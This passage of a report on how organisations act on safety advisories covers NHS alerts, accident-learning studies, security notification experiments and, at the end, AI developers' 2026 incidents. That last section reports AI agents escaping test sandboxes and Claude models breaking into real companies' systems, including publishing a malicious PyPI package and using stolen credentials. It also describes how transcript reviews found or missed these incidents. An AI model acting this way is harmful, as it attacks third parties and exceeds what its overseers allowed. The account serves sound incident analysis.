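Nurses pass a nasogastric tube through the nose into the stomach to feed patients who cannot swallow. If the tube ends up in a lung, feeding through it can kill the patient. In February 2005 the National Patient Safety Agency, which analysed incident reports from across the NHS, told trusts to abandon two common checks of the tube's position, blue litmus paper and the "whoosh" test, in which a nurse blows air down the tube and listens for it over the stomach. The agency said nurses should instead draw some fluid back up the tube, measure its acidity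 with pH paper, and feed the patient if the reading was 5.5 or lower.

Fifteen of the 20 hospital trusts said they had written or revised a policy, but the researchers obtained only seven policies from them. At one trust, a nurse who had introduced pH paper as early as 1999 and was said to be ahead of her field made small changes to the guidelines after the alert. The guidelines, which every ward displayed, still recommended the whoosh test. They also stated that it "should be used in isolation to confirm placement", apparently because someone had left out the word "not".

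On the wards, 67% of staff said they used pH paper when inserting a tube, but only 49% used it before each feed, and 17% did no test before feeding. Eight per cent still used the whoosh test at insertion. Of 130 staff asked for the acidity range at which feeding was safe, 40 did not know and five gave an alkaline range, which would be dangerous.

The evidence on supplies is less clear. The team reported seeing pH paper on 36% of wards, but also reported that most wards had it. Some of the 170 wards may never have fed anyone by tube, so they would not have needed it. More worryingly, litmus paper was still available on 16 wards.

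#### Latex

Some people react severely to latex, a natural rubber that was then common in gloves, syringes, blood pressure cuffs and mattresses. In May 2005 the agency told trusts to produce a comprehensive policy to protect both patients and staff. The workplace safety regulator, HSE, had already warned trusts about the risk latex gloves posed to staff, and many treated the new alert as a repeat. Managers in one hospital trust and four primary care trusts told the researchers that their policy covered the alert, but these policies dealt only with gloves and staff. Most community nurses had never considered that other equipment might contain latex.

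Trusts checked the new alert against an older, narrower problem, and nobody had clear responsibility for the rest of what it covered. In four hospital trusts, work began properly only after the agency telephoned to ask why the alert was still open. A respondent at one of them said, "Everyone thought someone else was doing something." At another trust, three senior managers named three different people as the lead.

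Some trusts were also safer than their staff knew. Only 45% of ward staff thought they had latex-free oxygen masks and drip lines, but the researchers found them on more than 70% of wards. Two ambulance trusts had switched to buying only latex-free equipment without telling their crews about the danger or the solution. An auditor who interviewed only front-line staff would have failed both, although they had removed the hazard more thoroughly than most other trusts.

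The radiotherapy alert also shows that a trust can have good safety practices but poor records of its response. Four of the five trusts could not produce documents showing how they had responded, yet they had several independent checks on each treatment. The researchers looked at only two plans per trust, too few to show how often the checks failed.

### What got in the way

Liaison officers had little time for the job, and 61% spent 2% to 10% of their working hours on it. In the nine months from October 2006 they received 96 alerts, sometimes several on the same day. Many officers had no clinical training and could not tell what an item of equipment was for. Staff in mental health and community services complained that most alerts did not concern them, and feared that important ones would be missed.

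Alerts reached managers quickly by e-mail but often went no further. Each level of management passed on only those it thought relevant. In two community clinics, 22 staff had no working computer between them. Nearly all the primary care trusts had merged, and some had lost the files of officers who had left. Where private companies owned or serviced the buildings, as many as four organisations could share responsibility for one food trolley, and porters or catering staff in 10 of 19 interviews had never heard of the trolley alert.

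Some professionals disagreed with the alerts. Five medical directors doubted that severe latex allergy was common enough to justify the work. A facilities director said the trust had discussed the hand rub alert with fire officers but believed infection was a greater danger than fire, which may well have been right. A trust that took this view and recorded its reasons would have made a defensible decision, but the database allowed trusts to close the alert only as "complete" or "not relevant".

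Lowson and colleagues said a trust's own policy should at least name the executive in charge and a deputy for the liaison officer, and explain how the trust would monitor what staff did as well as who received the alert. Of the 110 policies that trusts sent them, 60 described monitoring as part of the system, although this generally meant a report to a committee. Staff wanted shorter alerts, a plain explanation of each device and who might use it, and fewer alerts that did not apply to them.

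### Marking patients before surgery

A 2005 alert told hospitals in England and Wales how to avoid operating on the wrong part of the body, chiefly by marking the site on the patient beforehand. Researchers interviewed consultant surgeons and senior nurses in eye surgery, orthopaedics and urology at 11 hospitals in the year before the alert and again 12 to 15 months afterwards. The share of surgeons who said they routinely marked their patients rose from 48% to 85%.

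This is a large change, and unlike the York and Cardiff team, these researchers knew what surgeons had said beforehand. But they had no comparison group of hospitals without the alert, so part of the rise may have come from publicity about wrong-site operations that would have reached surgeons anyway. The figures are also self-reported, and surgeons had seen the right answer in the alert.

Surgeons were inconsistent in following the detailed instructions on how to mark patients, the specialties continued to differ, and some surgeons changed their practice but still held their earlier views. The alert also had unwanted effects. Staff complained of more bureaucracy, and some marks were made hastily so that the ward could release the patient to the operating theatre. Others worried that responsibility was now spread across too many people. A radiotherapy worker had raised a similar concern with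 the York and Cardiff team, saying that somebody who knows that three colleagues will check the work may take less care over it.

### Feeding tubes after 2005

The national bodies kept issuing alerts about the placement of nasogastric tubes. The National Patient Safety Agency issued a fuller alert in 2011 and another in 2012, which warned against flushing a tube before confirming its position. In December 2013 NHS England, which had taken over the alerts, warned that staff still needed to check the tube's position when using new devices to guide it.

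Between 2011 and 2016 the NHS recorded 95 incidents in which fluid or medicine entered a patient's lungs or chest through a misplaced tube. This is a small number compared with how many tubes hospitals placed. Without a comparable count from before 2005, it cannot show whether the alerts reduced the danger. But the incidents do show that hospitals were still using some tubes without an effective check after trusts had declared the earlier alerts complete.

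In July 2016 NHS Improvement, which had taken over the alerts, asked trust boards to find out whether their organisations had really carried out the earlier ones. This was sensible because it made senior managers check the original declaration, but trusts responded with another declaration. Two trusts were still overdue in March 2019, nearly two years after the deadline, and none were in July. In 2020 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch published a national investigation of how staff place and check these tubes. The danger remained after five alerts, even though the database showed no outstanding actions for nearly all trusts.

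### Why fewer overdue alerts may not mean safer care

The charity Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), which supports injured patients and their families, has published counts of the alerts that trusts had not marked as complete by the deadline. A trust with three overdue alerts adds three to the count.

| Date | Overdue entries |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | 2,124 |
| February 2011 | 654 |
| July 2011 | 455 |
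| January 2014 | 141 |
| March 2019 | 64 |
| July 2019 | 35 |

The figure fell by 93% in the first four years. In *Patient Safety Alerts* (2014), the charity AvMA welcomed a massive improvement in compliance and wondered whether it would have happened without public scrutiny. AvMA campaigns on the issue, but it took the figures from the NHS's own database, so the counts are reliable.

Figures for completed alerts, however, only count what trusts entered in the system. In *Implementation of Patient Safety Alerts* (2011), the charity AvMA pointed out that the system relied entirely on trusts' own declarations. It thought it very likely that some trusts had declared alerts complete when they were not, and a few checks by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care in England, supported this. A primary care trust could mark an alert complete once it had dealt with its own part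 and sent the alert to family doctors and dentists, who did not have to confirm anything.

False entries could easily outnumber overdue ones. As an invented example, if 400 trusts each had to answer 50 alerts, there would be 20,000 entries. If 141 were overdue and one in ten of the rest had been signed off wrongly, nearly 2,000 alerts would not have been carried out but would not be counted as overdue. The number of overdue entries could then fall to zero with little change in the number of patients at risk.

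National bodies issued no new patient safety alerts between March 2012 and December 2013, so trusts had almost two years to clear old entries without new ones falling due. *An organisation losing its memory?* (Cousins, 2020), a report for AvMA, showed that by 2019 the NHS was issuing far fewer alerts than a decade earlier. Cousins, who had been head of safe medication practice at the agency that once wrote the alerts, wanted the NHS to go back to issuing them for known risks as well as new ones.

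Public pressure may lead a trust to update its database entries before it changes its practice. In January 2014 Southend University Hospital had the most overdue alerts in the country, seven, of which two were more than five years late. Its board had not discussed them. CQC inspectors knew about them and still reported in 2013 that the trust met the required standards. After the trust saw a draft of AvMA's report, it told the charity that it now believed it complied with all seven. AvMA had no way to verify this. The staff may have finished the work years earlier and failed to update the database, or somebody may have decided that the work already done was enough. Either way, the next count would no longer include the seven alerts, with no evidence that anything had changed on the wards.

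Honest reporting can also increase the number of alerts listed as overdue. One trust declared that it had completed an alert about accidentally connecting patients' oxygen tubes to air outlets. Three patients were then briefly connected to air instead of oxygen, without harm, and the trust withdrew its declaration and became overdue. Cousins pointed out that manufacturers did not yet supply every epidural product with the new safer connectors, so no trust could have fully complied with the alert about these connectors. Only three trusts were listed as late in March 2019, and he asked how the others had signed off.

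He used freedom of information requests to ask the 44 trusts with overdue alerts whether they had had any incidents involving the same risks. Of the 43 that replied, six reported ten incidents, including the three with oxygen. He did not ask trusts that had declared the alerts complete, so the replies do not show whether trusts with overdue alerts were less safe. According to the replies, some delays happened because a trust was waiting for equipment or a national code of practice, the member of staff in charge had left, or somebody had forgotten to forward the alert. One trust was late because it would not close an alert until it had done every part of it, however minor.

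### The redesign of 2019

By 2019 the government wanted the Care Quality Commission (CQC) to look harder at alerts, which several bodies were still sending in different styles. In *Opening the door to change*, the CQC had called for a committee to set one standard for all alerts. The new National Patient Safety Alerts are for risks that are more likely than not to cause at least one avoidable death or disability in England each year. Issuing bodies must set out clear actions for trusts, and a senior executive must sign off the response.

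The CQC told Cousins that it would be able to choose alerts from this smaller set and test whether trusts had reliable ways of receiving and carrying them out. Failure to carry one out would breach the regulation on safe care and treatment. This is closer to the York and Cardiff method than any earlier check, but it would mainly test a trust's systems. Inspectors could find a good system, with a named lead and minutes of every meeting, without looking in the cupboards to see whether staff had carried out the alert. In 2019 the CQC had no central record of what it had done about trusts that ignored alerts, and its enforcement staff knew of one case.

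Cousins worried about the older alerts. The NHS had published 137 since 2002 and archived 75 of them, and it was unclear whether trusts still had to follow the archived ones. One of these, from 2007, concerned staff injecting oral medicines into a vein. The NHS archived it in the same year that reports of medicines given by the wrong route rose by 23%. Staff may have been reporting more of these errors rather than making more, but the timing was still odd. In the 2019 investigation that prompted his comments, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch found that the NHS did little to monitor or evaluate its national safety actions, and did so inconsistently.

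A fall in overdue entries under the new system would have the same weaknesses as AvMA's earlier counts. To judge whether the redesign worked, researchers would have to return to the wards, unannounced if possible, and check some alerts that trusts had closed years before, because practice can lapse even after a truthful sign-off as staff leave and supplies change.

### How far hospitals resemble other operators

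Self-declaration is probably unreliable wherever the person who signs is remote from the work, as the written assurance from Davis-Besse showed. Hospitals have an added difficulty because many alerts require hundreds of nurses to change their daily practice, such as by checking a feeding tube before every meal.

Hospitals receive more notices than most reactor operators get from the NRC, and in 2006 they faced little penalty for a false sign-off. A licensee that answers the NRC under oath, and may have to show its drawings to an inspector, has stronger reasons to be careful. The gap between sign-off and practice on English wards in 2006 and 2007 is therefore a poor guide to the gap at a nuclear plant, and may be a poor guide to English wards now.

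Hospital alerts also usually name both the fault and the remedy. When a regulator recalls a batch of breathing tubes, trusts need only find that batch and remove it. Most of the eleven alerts were of this kind or prescribed a new routine, so the audits show how well trusts followed instructions but little about whether they would look for a weakness that nobody had described. The latex alert came closest to testing this, since each trust had to find out for itself which of its equipment contained rubber, and many staff had considered only the gloves.

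## Statistical studies and field experiments

The audits of English hospitals showed what recipients did after an alert, but they could not show how much the alert itself had changed because they had no comparison group of hospitals that had not received it. Researchers have tried to address this problem in two ways. Some use decades of accident records to test whether one firm's accidents make other firms safer. Others send warnings to organisations chosen at random and check who fixes the fault.

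Accident records show little about whether notices prevent very rare events. In the earlier example of a fault that appears about once a decade in a fleet of 104 reactors, a notice that halved the rate would raise the chance of a decade without the fault from 37% to 61%. Such a decade is therefore weak evidence that the notice worked, so researchers have mostly studied industries with many smaller accidents.

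### Airlines

Operators of the same machine do not always adopt one another's changes. British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on its Concordes in 1995, and investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had not made them. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used this case to introduce a study of why some airlines learn more than others. They followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents in total. They calculated each airline's yearly rate of events per 100,000 departures, which averaged about four.

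An airline's own accidents reduced later ones most when the earlier accidents had different causes from one another. Airlines whose recent events were one standard deviation more varied in cause had a rate about 1.7 events lower. An executive told the researchers about two accidents at one airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The airline eventually traced both to its emphasis on leaving on time, and the executive thought it had investigated that deeply only because the two accidents seemed so unrelated.

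This may help explain literal checks. A notice about one accident encourages readers to look for one cause, while a notice about several dissimilar events might lead them to look for a shared weakness. Haunschild and Sullivan did not study notices, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

Their evidence on learning from other airlines is less convincing. Across all 310 airlines, they found no reliable link between an airline's rate and the industry's experience. When they split the sample by how many types of aircraft each airline flew, the rate fell with industry experience at airlines with varied fleets, which they call generalists, but not at specialists. They suggest that the FAA may put more pressure on generalists, or that generalists have better access to information and departments that analyse it. Under the first explanation, an advisory would work through pressure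 from inspectors, and under the second, through the information it contains.

The data cannot distinguish between them, because Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience as the total miles flown by all US airlines, not as accidents at other airlines. They acknowledge that this total rises every year, along with anything else that improved over the period, such as aircraft technology and regulation. The size of the estimate also calls for caution because, taken literally and assuming natural logarithms, one of their models implies that doubling the industry's miles would cut the rate at generalists by about five events per 100,000 departures, when their average was below three.

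### How random data can look like learning

In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder identify a more general problem. Many studies try to explain an organisation's current chance of failure by its running totals of successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder ran the usual regression on 1,000 sets of random data in which the chance of failure was always 1%, so no learning could have taken place. A standard significance test should give a false positive 5% of the time, but here it did so in about half the cases or more.

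The order of events biases a regression of failure on an organisation's past successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, an organisation has only successes, so among attempts with the same number of past failures, the failure always comes last, when the count of successes is highest. The regression therefore makes past successes look harmful and, to compensate, makes past failures look helpful. The usual significance tests also assume that a variable settles around an average, which a running total never does.

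Bennett and Snyder then analysed about 110,000 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. On a subset of transplant centres, the usual regression suggested that the centres learned from patients' deaths, but the same regression on random data gave an effect about twice as large. When the researchers looked only at each centre's previous operation, a death within a day was followed by a slightly higher risk of another.

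Bennett and Snyder list Haunschild and Sullivan's paper among those with a similar design, but they do not claim to have refuted it, since extra controls may weaken the problem. Haunschild and Sullivan also counted each airline's events over the previous three years, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder propose. Their finding about an airline's own accidents is therefore more reliable than their finding about industry miles, which are measured as a running total. Only the finding about industry miles bears directly on whether operators learn from someone else's failure.

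### Railroads

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads with accident rates far from their targets benefited less from their own experience, and more from that of other railroads, than those with rates close to their targets. If this is right, operators that are doing about as well as they expect, probably the majority, will pay the least attention to an advisory.

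The main weakness is that researchers in this field usually have to infer a firm's target from its past record and its peers, and a railroad's managers may have aimed at something else. The paper is also on Bennett and Snyder's list of studies that use running totals.

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, went back to the same industry and period with a question much closer to this report's. They separated four ways in which a railroad might learn from an accident:

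- It analyses its own accidents.
- It copies what another railroad did after an accident.
- It adopts recommendations that an outside agency made after investigating a particular accident.
- It responds to a regulator that has acted on a pattern of accidents across the industry.

In one study, railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, and they did so through outside agencies' recommendations and regulators' interventions. This is the best statistical evidence that news of an accident has less effect by itself than an official document that follows it. News of a derailment reaches every railroad within hours, so if news were enough, railroads would improve after others' accidents whether or not anyone had made a recommendation.

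The result could still mislead because investigators probably make more recommendations when an accident has a clear and fixable cause that railroads might have fixed unprompted. Regulatory interventions also include binding rules, so the result is better evidence for the effect of outside agencies in general than for the effect of voluntary notices. This distinction matters less for Dahlin and Baum's conclusion that learning from failures is too important to be left to organisations alone.

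### Coal mines and the strength of oversight

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined whether US coal mining organisations learn from disasters, including those at other organisations. According to a press release from BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident in a coal mine cuts the likelihood of another by about 85%, and the effect is gone after five years.

The 85% figure most naturally describes the mine that had the accident, so it is a poor guide to what happens at a mine that only hears about one. Even at the mine that had the accident, learning is only one explanation, because managers may halt production or seal the dangerous section after a death, and inspectors visit more often. The fading of the effect is more relevant to advisories. If the lesson of a death in one's own mine lasts five years, the lesson of a notice about a death elsewhere is unlikely to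 last longer, and a regulator that sends a notice once and never returns to it should expect little of its effect to remain a decade later.

Madsen and Vinit Desai later studied regulators and other industry-wide overseers in *No Firm Is an Island* (2018). Their worldwide sample of large airlines operating between 1981 and 2011 let them compare strong oversight with weak. They found that the strength and activity of the overseers' monitoring influenced how fast airlines learned from failure. This fits the first explanation for the US generalists, that the FAA presses them harder. But countries with strong regulators also tend to have richer airlines, newer aircraft and better airports, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

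### Press releases about another firm's fine

*Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) studies press releases about workplaces with serious violations, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing in 2009. OSHA generally issued one only if the fine reached a cutoff of about $40,000. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff are much alike except for the press release, so Johnson could compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

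After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's fine, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of it, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The comparison would not be valid if officials raised fines above the cutoff for a press release in cases they wanted to publicise. OSHA also finds violations only where it inspects, and a press release could change which workplaces it inspects. The fall in injuries makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

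OSHA addressed these press releases to the public as news and did not ask neighbouring employers to check anything. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, so the press releases probably worked more as a threat than as a lesson. The neighbouring employers also had little to discover, because OSHA's rules were already public and an employer can usually see whether a machine has a guard. By contrast, staff at Palo Verde could not have found the gas in the sump pipes by reading about another plant's fine and deciding to be more careful.

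### Warnings to owners of vulnerable computers

Computer security researchers scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, warn some of the owners, and scan again to see which owners fixed the flaw. Safety regulators can rarely do the same.

The largest early experiment followed the disclosure on 7 April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, including passwords. Durumeric, Li, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable. About two months later, some 3% still were. General publicity evidently persuaded most of these sites' owners to act, a higher response than records suggest for most safety notices. But Heartbleed was front-page news, checking for it took minutes, and the repair was a software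 update.

Three weeks after the news broke, the researchers e-mailed the registered contacts for about half of the networks that still had vulnerable machines. The other half served as a control group for just over a week. Three later teams ran similar experiments. Li, Durumeric, Czyz and colleagues tested different recipients and wordings (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Stock, Pellegrino, Rossow and colleagues compared ways of reaching website owners (*Hey, You Have a Problem*, 2016). Maass, Stöver, Pridöhl and colleagues wrote to website owners in Germany whose visitor-tracking settings exposed them to liability under privacy law (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2021).

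| Experiment | Who received a warning | What the warning contained | Result against the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, 2014 | Contacts for networks with vulnerable machines, about 150,000 machines in all | The flaw and the recipient's own affected machines | 39.5% repaired within eight days, against 26.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Thousands of network contacts, directly or through national computer emergency teams | A short or a detailed account of the recipient's own problem | With the best method, about 11% more of the contacts acted |
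| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Owners of 35,832 vulnerable websites, by several routes | A report on the recipient's own site | A real but marginal increase; 74.5% of sites still vulnerable after a month |
| Maass and colleagues, 2021 | Owners of German websites, from a sample of 4,754 | The site's own privacy fault, with a tool for checking it | 56.6% repaired, against 9.2% |

Because the researchers chose the control groups at random, the differences in the last column are effects of the warnings. The Heartbleed result also separates the effect of a direct warning from that of news coverage better than any of the accident statistics. Both groups had been exposed to three weeks of headlines, yet a message naming the recipient's own machines still raised repairs by almost half.

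The effects vary a great deal, partly because some notices never reach the people who could act on them. In the 2016 website experiment, only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%) reached someone. When the owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. That comes to a little over 2% of all the sites, so a better-written report could hardly have helped. (Owners who open such a message are probably more conscientious than the rest, so the 40% would not hold if everyone had opened it.) Safety regulators know whom to write to, and a nuclear licensee receives the NRC's letters. But the English hospital alerts often stopped at a middle manager before reaching those who could act.

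Li and colleagues got the best results by writing directly to the network's own contact and including the details in the message. Most recipients still did nothing, many who acted repaired only some of their machines, and repeating the message did not help. These partial repairs are worse than checking only what an advisory names, because the recipients had a list of what was wrong.

The German experiment, the only one in which owners risked legal trouble, had by far the largest effect. Of the owners who received a letter from a legal research group presenting the fault as a breach of the law, 76.3% repaired it, compared with 33.9% of those who received an e-mail from computer scientists presenting it as a privacy problem. None of the senders could punish recipients, who seem to have responded to the trustworthy form of a letter and to the possibility that someone else would enforce the law.

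*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the sender of a warning had power over the recipients. A Dutch internet provider dealt with home customers whose devices were infected. E-mail alone worked no better than no warning. When the provider cut off customers' normal internet access until they dealt with the infection, 92% of infections were gone within two weeks, compared with 58% to 74% among customers who received no warning. The sample was small and consisted of households, but the difference between e-mail and disconnection resembles that between an advisory and an order.

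### Government warnings

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US critical infrastructure from computer attacks, routinely sends such warnings. Since early 2023 it has scanned for flaws that ransomware gangs are known to exploit, and its staff contact the owners of the affected devices. The message identifies the device and its internet address, explains how CISA found the flaw and describes the repair, which owners are not required to make.

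CISA reported 1,754 such notifications in 2023. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then repaired the device, otherwise protected it or took it offline. CISA had no control group, so this figure does not measure the effect of the warnings. More than a quarter of unwarned owners in the Heartbleed experiment made the repair within eight days, while fewer than a tenth of unwarned owners in the German experiment ever did. The true effect of CISA's warnings could therefore lie almost anywhere below 49 percentage points. The agency also states that organisations that sign up for its free regular scans typically reduce their exposure by 40% in the first year, but those organisations probably already intended to improve.

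CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. The catalogue is a general warning and does not tell organisations which of their machines are affected. Federal civilian agencies must repair every listed flaw by a deadline, while CISA only urges everyone else to do so. Bitsight (2024) found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines, although all of them had access to the same catalogue. Bitsight has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security ratings. Federal agencies also differ from private firms in ways other than the duty to repair, including that CISA scans their networks and sends them the results.

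Few randomised trials have tested letters from safety regulators. One, run for the US Department of Labor, tested redesigned versions of the letters and reminders that accompany OSHA citations, which modestly raised the share of employers who responded. The trial measured replies to the agency, not injuries, so an employer who replied promptly but changed nothing would have counted as a success. The evidence for inspections is stronger. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state regulator had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces.

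Two trials by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, show how much a letter's content can matter. Sacarny and colleagues (2016) reported that letters telling doctors they prescribed far more controlled drugs than their peers had no detectable effect. A later trial covered about 5,000 doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine, an antipsychotic often given inappropriately to patients with dementia. Medicare sent more forceful warning letters to about half of them, chosen at random. The letters said that the doctor's prescribing was under review and went out three times. Over nine months, the doctors who received them prescribed about 11% less quetiapine than the others (Sacarny and colleagues, 2018). Repetition seems to have done no harm here, although it achieved nothing in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the sender was not backed by a reviewer.

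### What carries over to a general advisory

In nearly all these experiments the sender had already done the search. The recipient learned that one of its own machines, websites or prescribing records was at fault, so in terms of the decision rule p was close to 1 and the search took almost no effort. The recipient of a general advisory still has to find out whether it has the fault. The experiments therefore measure whether operators make a repair when someone shows them the problem, which is only the last step in responding to an advisory.

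For most owners in computer security, the results are probably an upper limit, because an owner who ignores a fault on a named machine is unlikely to look for one that may not exist. That limit does not hold for other industries, because a reactor operator has far more reason to read a letter from the NRC than a website owner has to trust a stranger's e-mail. The comparison within each experiment applies to other industries better than the percentages do. The closest parallel to these warnings in the nuclear records is the call to Palo Verde from another plant's engineer.

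Regulators could sometimes make a general advisory more specific with little effort. They often hold design documents, licence conditions and past inspection reports, and could use them to list the plants that appear to have the same relay or pipe arrangement. Operators left off the list might conclude that they are safe. Any list the NRC had made before the Byron incident would have missed the flaw in the relays.

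The experiments also depend on an outcome that anyone can observe. A scan shows within seconds whether an owner has updated a server, but it can't show whether an engineer has reviewed a relay drawing. A regulator who counted replies instead would again be counting sign-offs.

A variant of the Heartbleed experiment could better measure whether organisations search for vulnerable machines themselves. Researchers would list only half of each organisation's vulnerable machines in the warning, then check whether it had repaired the other half. An organisation that repaired those too would have searched its systems rather than checking only the listed machines. The researchers would have to delay sending the remaining addresses, as they already do with a control group.

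A safety regulator could run a similar test on its own notices wherever inspectors can measure the fault directly, such as gas in a pipe or a worn cable on a food trolley. It would send the advisory to half the operators, chosen at random, have inspectors check a sample from both halves for the fault a few months later, and then send it to the rest. This is hard to defend when the danger is urgent and every operator should be told at once. It is easier to defend for the many notices that regulators issue months or years after the event, where they could also vary the wording or require only some recipients to reply. The difference in faults found would include the effect of work that engineers did but did not record, which is missing from the replies and the files.

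## What AI developers did after the incidents of summer 2026

In most cases so far, a regulator wrote to the operators. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies instead learned of an accident from the competitor that caused it, and each had to decide whether to search its own records. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Other *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were running similar tests.

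In capture-the-flag tests, which are common, the developer gives a model a fictional scenario and tells it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers often switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure what it can do. The test machines should therefore have no internet connection unless the test requires one. Each run leaves a transcript of the model's written reasoning and actions, so a developer can check long afterwards whether the model got out of the test environment.

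### Anthropic's review

The fullest account of such a check is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

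On Monday 27 July Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. It also told Irregular, the security firm that had supplied the test environments. It published its account on 30 July, a week after the review began.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The company used AI agents because one person spending ten minutes on each transcript would have needed nearly twelve working years.

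In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

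Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected without either company knowing.

Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases where Claude had been able to reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. OpenAI's agents had got out through a previously unknown software flaw, but Claude used a connection that was already open. A search only for models exploiting such a flaw would have missed all three incidents. This was the more demanding kind of internal review, because Anthropic looked for the weakness behind OpenAI's accident.

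#### Whether OpenAI's disclosure caused it

The replies to NASA's aviation alerts left it unclear whether recipients had already begun the work when the alert arrived. The sequence is clearer for Anthropic, which started its search only after OpenAI's disclosure and named that disclosure as the reason. The earliest incident it found in July dated from April, and the transcripts had been available since then.

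Anthropic missed the problem despite a company-wide security effort that spring. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort began in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. More than three months of general security work did not uncover the problem, but a search prompted by a specific failure at another company found it within two days.

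Under the decision rule, Anthropic could have been expected to search its own transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure raised Anthropic's estimate of the chance that it had the same fault, and the search took little effort because the transcripts already existed and software could read them. The disclosure probably also made finding something less damaging, since the second company to admit a break-in attracts less blame than the first. Anthropic could even present its own case favourably, pointing out that it had found the incidents through a proactive review and that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not exploited a novel flaw to get out.

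These differences were real, but they resemble the ones Cook and Woods describe in organisations that discount someone else's accident. They did less harm here because Anthropic listed them after searching.

Anthropic also encouraged other AI laboratories to do similar reviews. This request worked like an advisory, although Anthropic is not a regulator. It was more specific than many advisories because it named Irregular. Any other developer that used the firm knew which runs to examine first, much as the engineers at Palo Verde knew which pipes to open after the call from another plant.

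### The incident the first review missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first review could have caught it, because the run was a cyber evaluation in an environment built by the same contractor, with the same accidental internet connection, and so fell within the scope Anthropic had set in July.

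Anthropic wanted to examine every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because it was in a hurry, it used an AI-driven search to choose the transcripts, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Nobody noticed the gap until August.

The task was hard because nobody had known which environments were connected, which was the original problem. Amtrak made a similar mistake when it worked out which trains could overturn by assuming they would approach the curve at a legal speed. Both operators decided where to look based on an assumption about their own systems that they should also have checked.

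The first review found three of the four incidents now known, and six of the seven runs. Based on that review, Anthropic said in July that the earliest incidents dated from April, a date that was three months too late.

Anthropic staff found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was to investigate the incidents. The prospect of an outside check therefore improved the review before METR had examined anything. Anthropic's preparation exposed something that counted against it, whereas preparing for an outside check can make an operator look better than it is, as it probably did in the York and Cardiff study.

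#### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all the transcripts from its own hacking team, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking and from the environments in which it trains models by trial and error. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

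This was a better design because the software looked for traces of a connection, so staff no longer had to know beforehand which environments were connected. The search also found the four known cases, which gave Anthropic some evidence that it could detect the fault. The voltage tests used before Byron could not detect the fault there. But four cases from one contractor's environments are a small test, and the 9.2 million transcripts might not have included an incident that left different traces.

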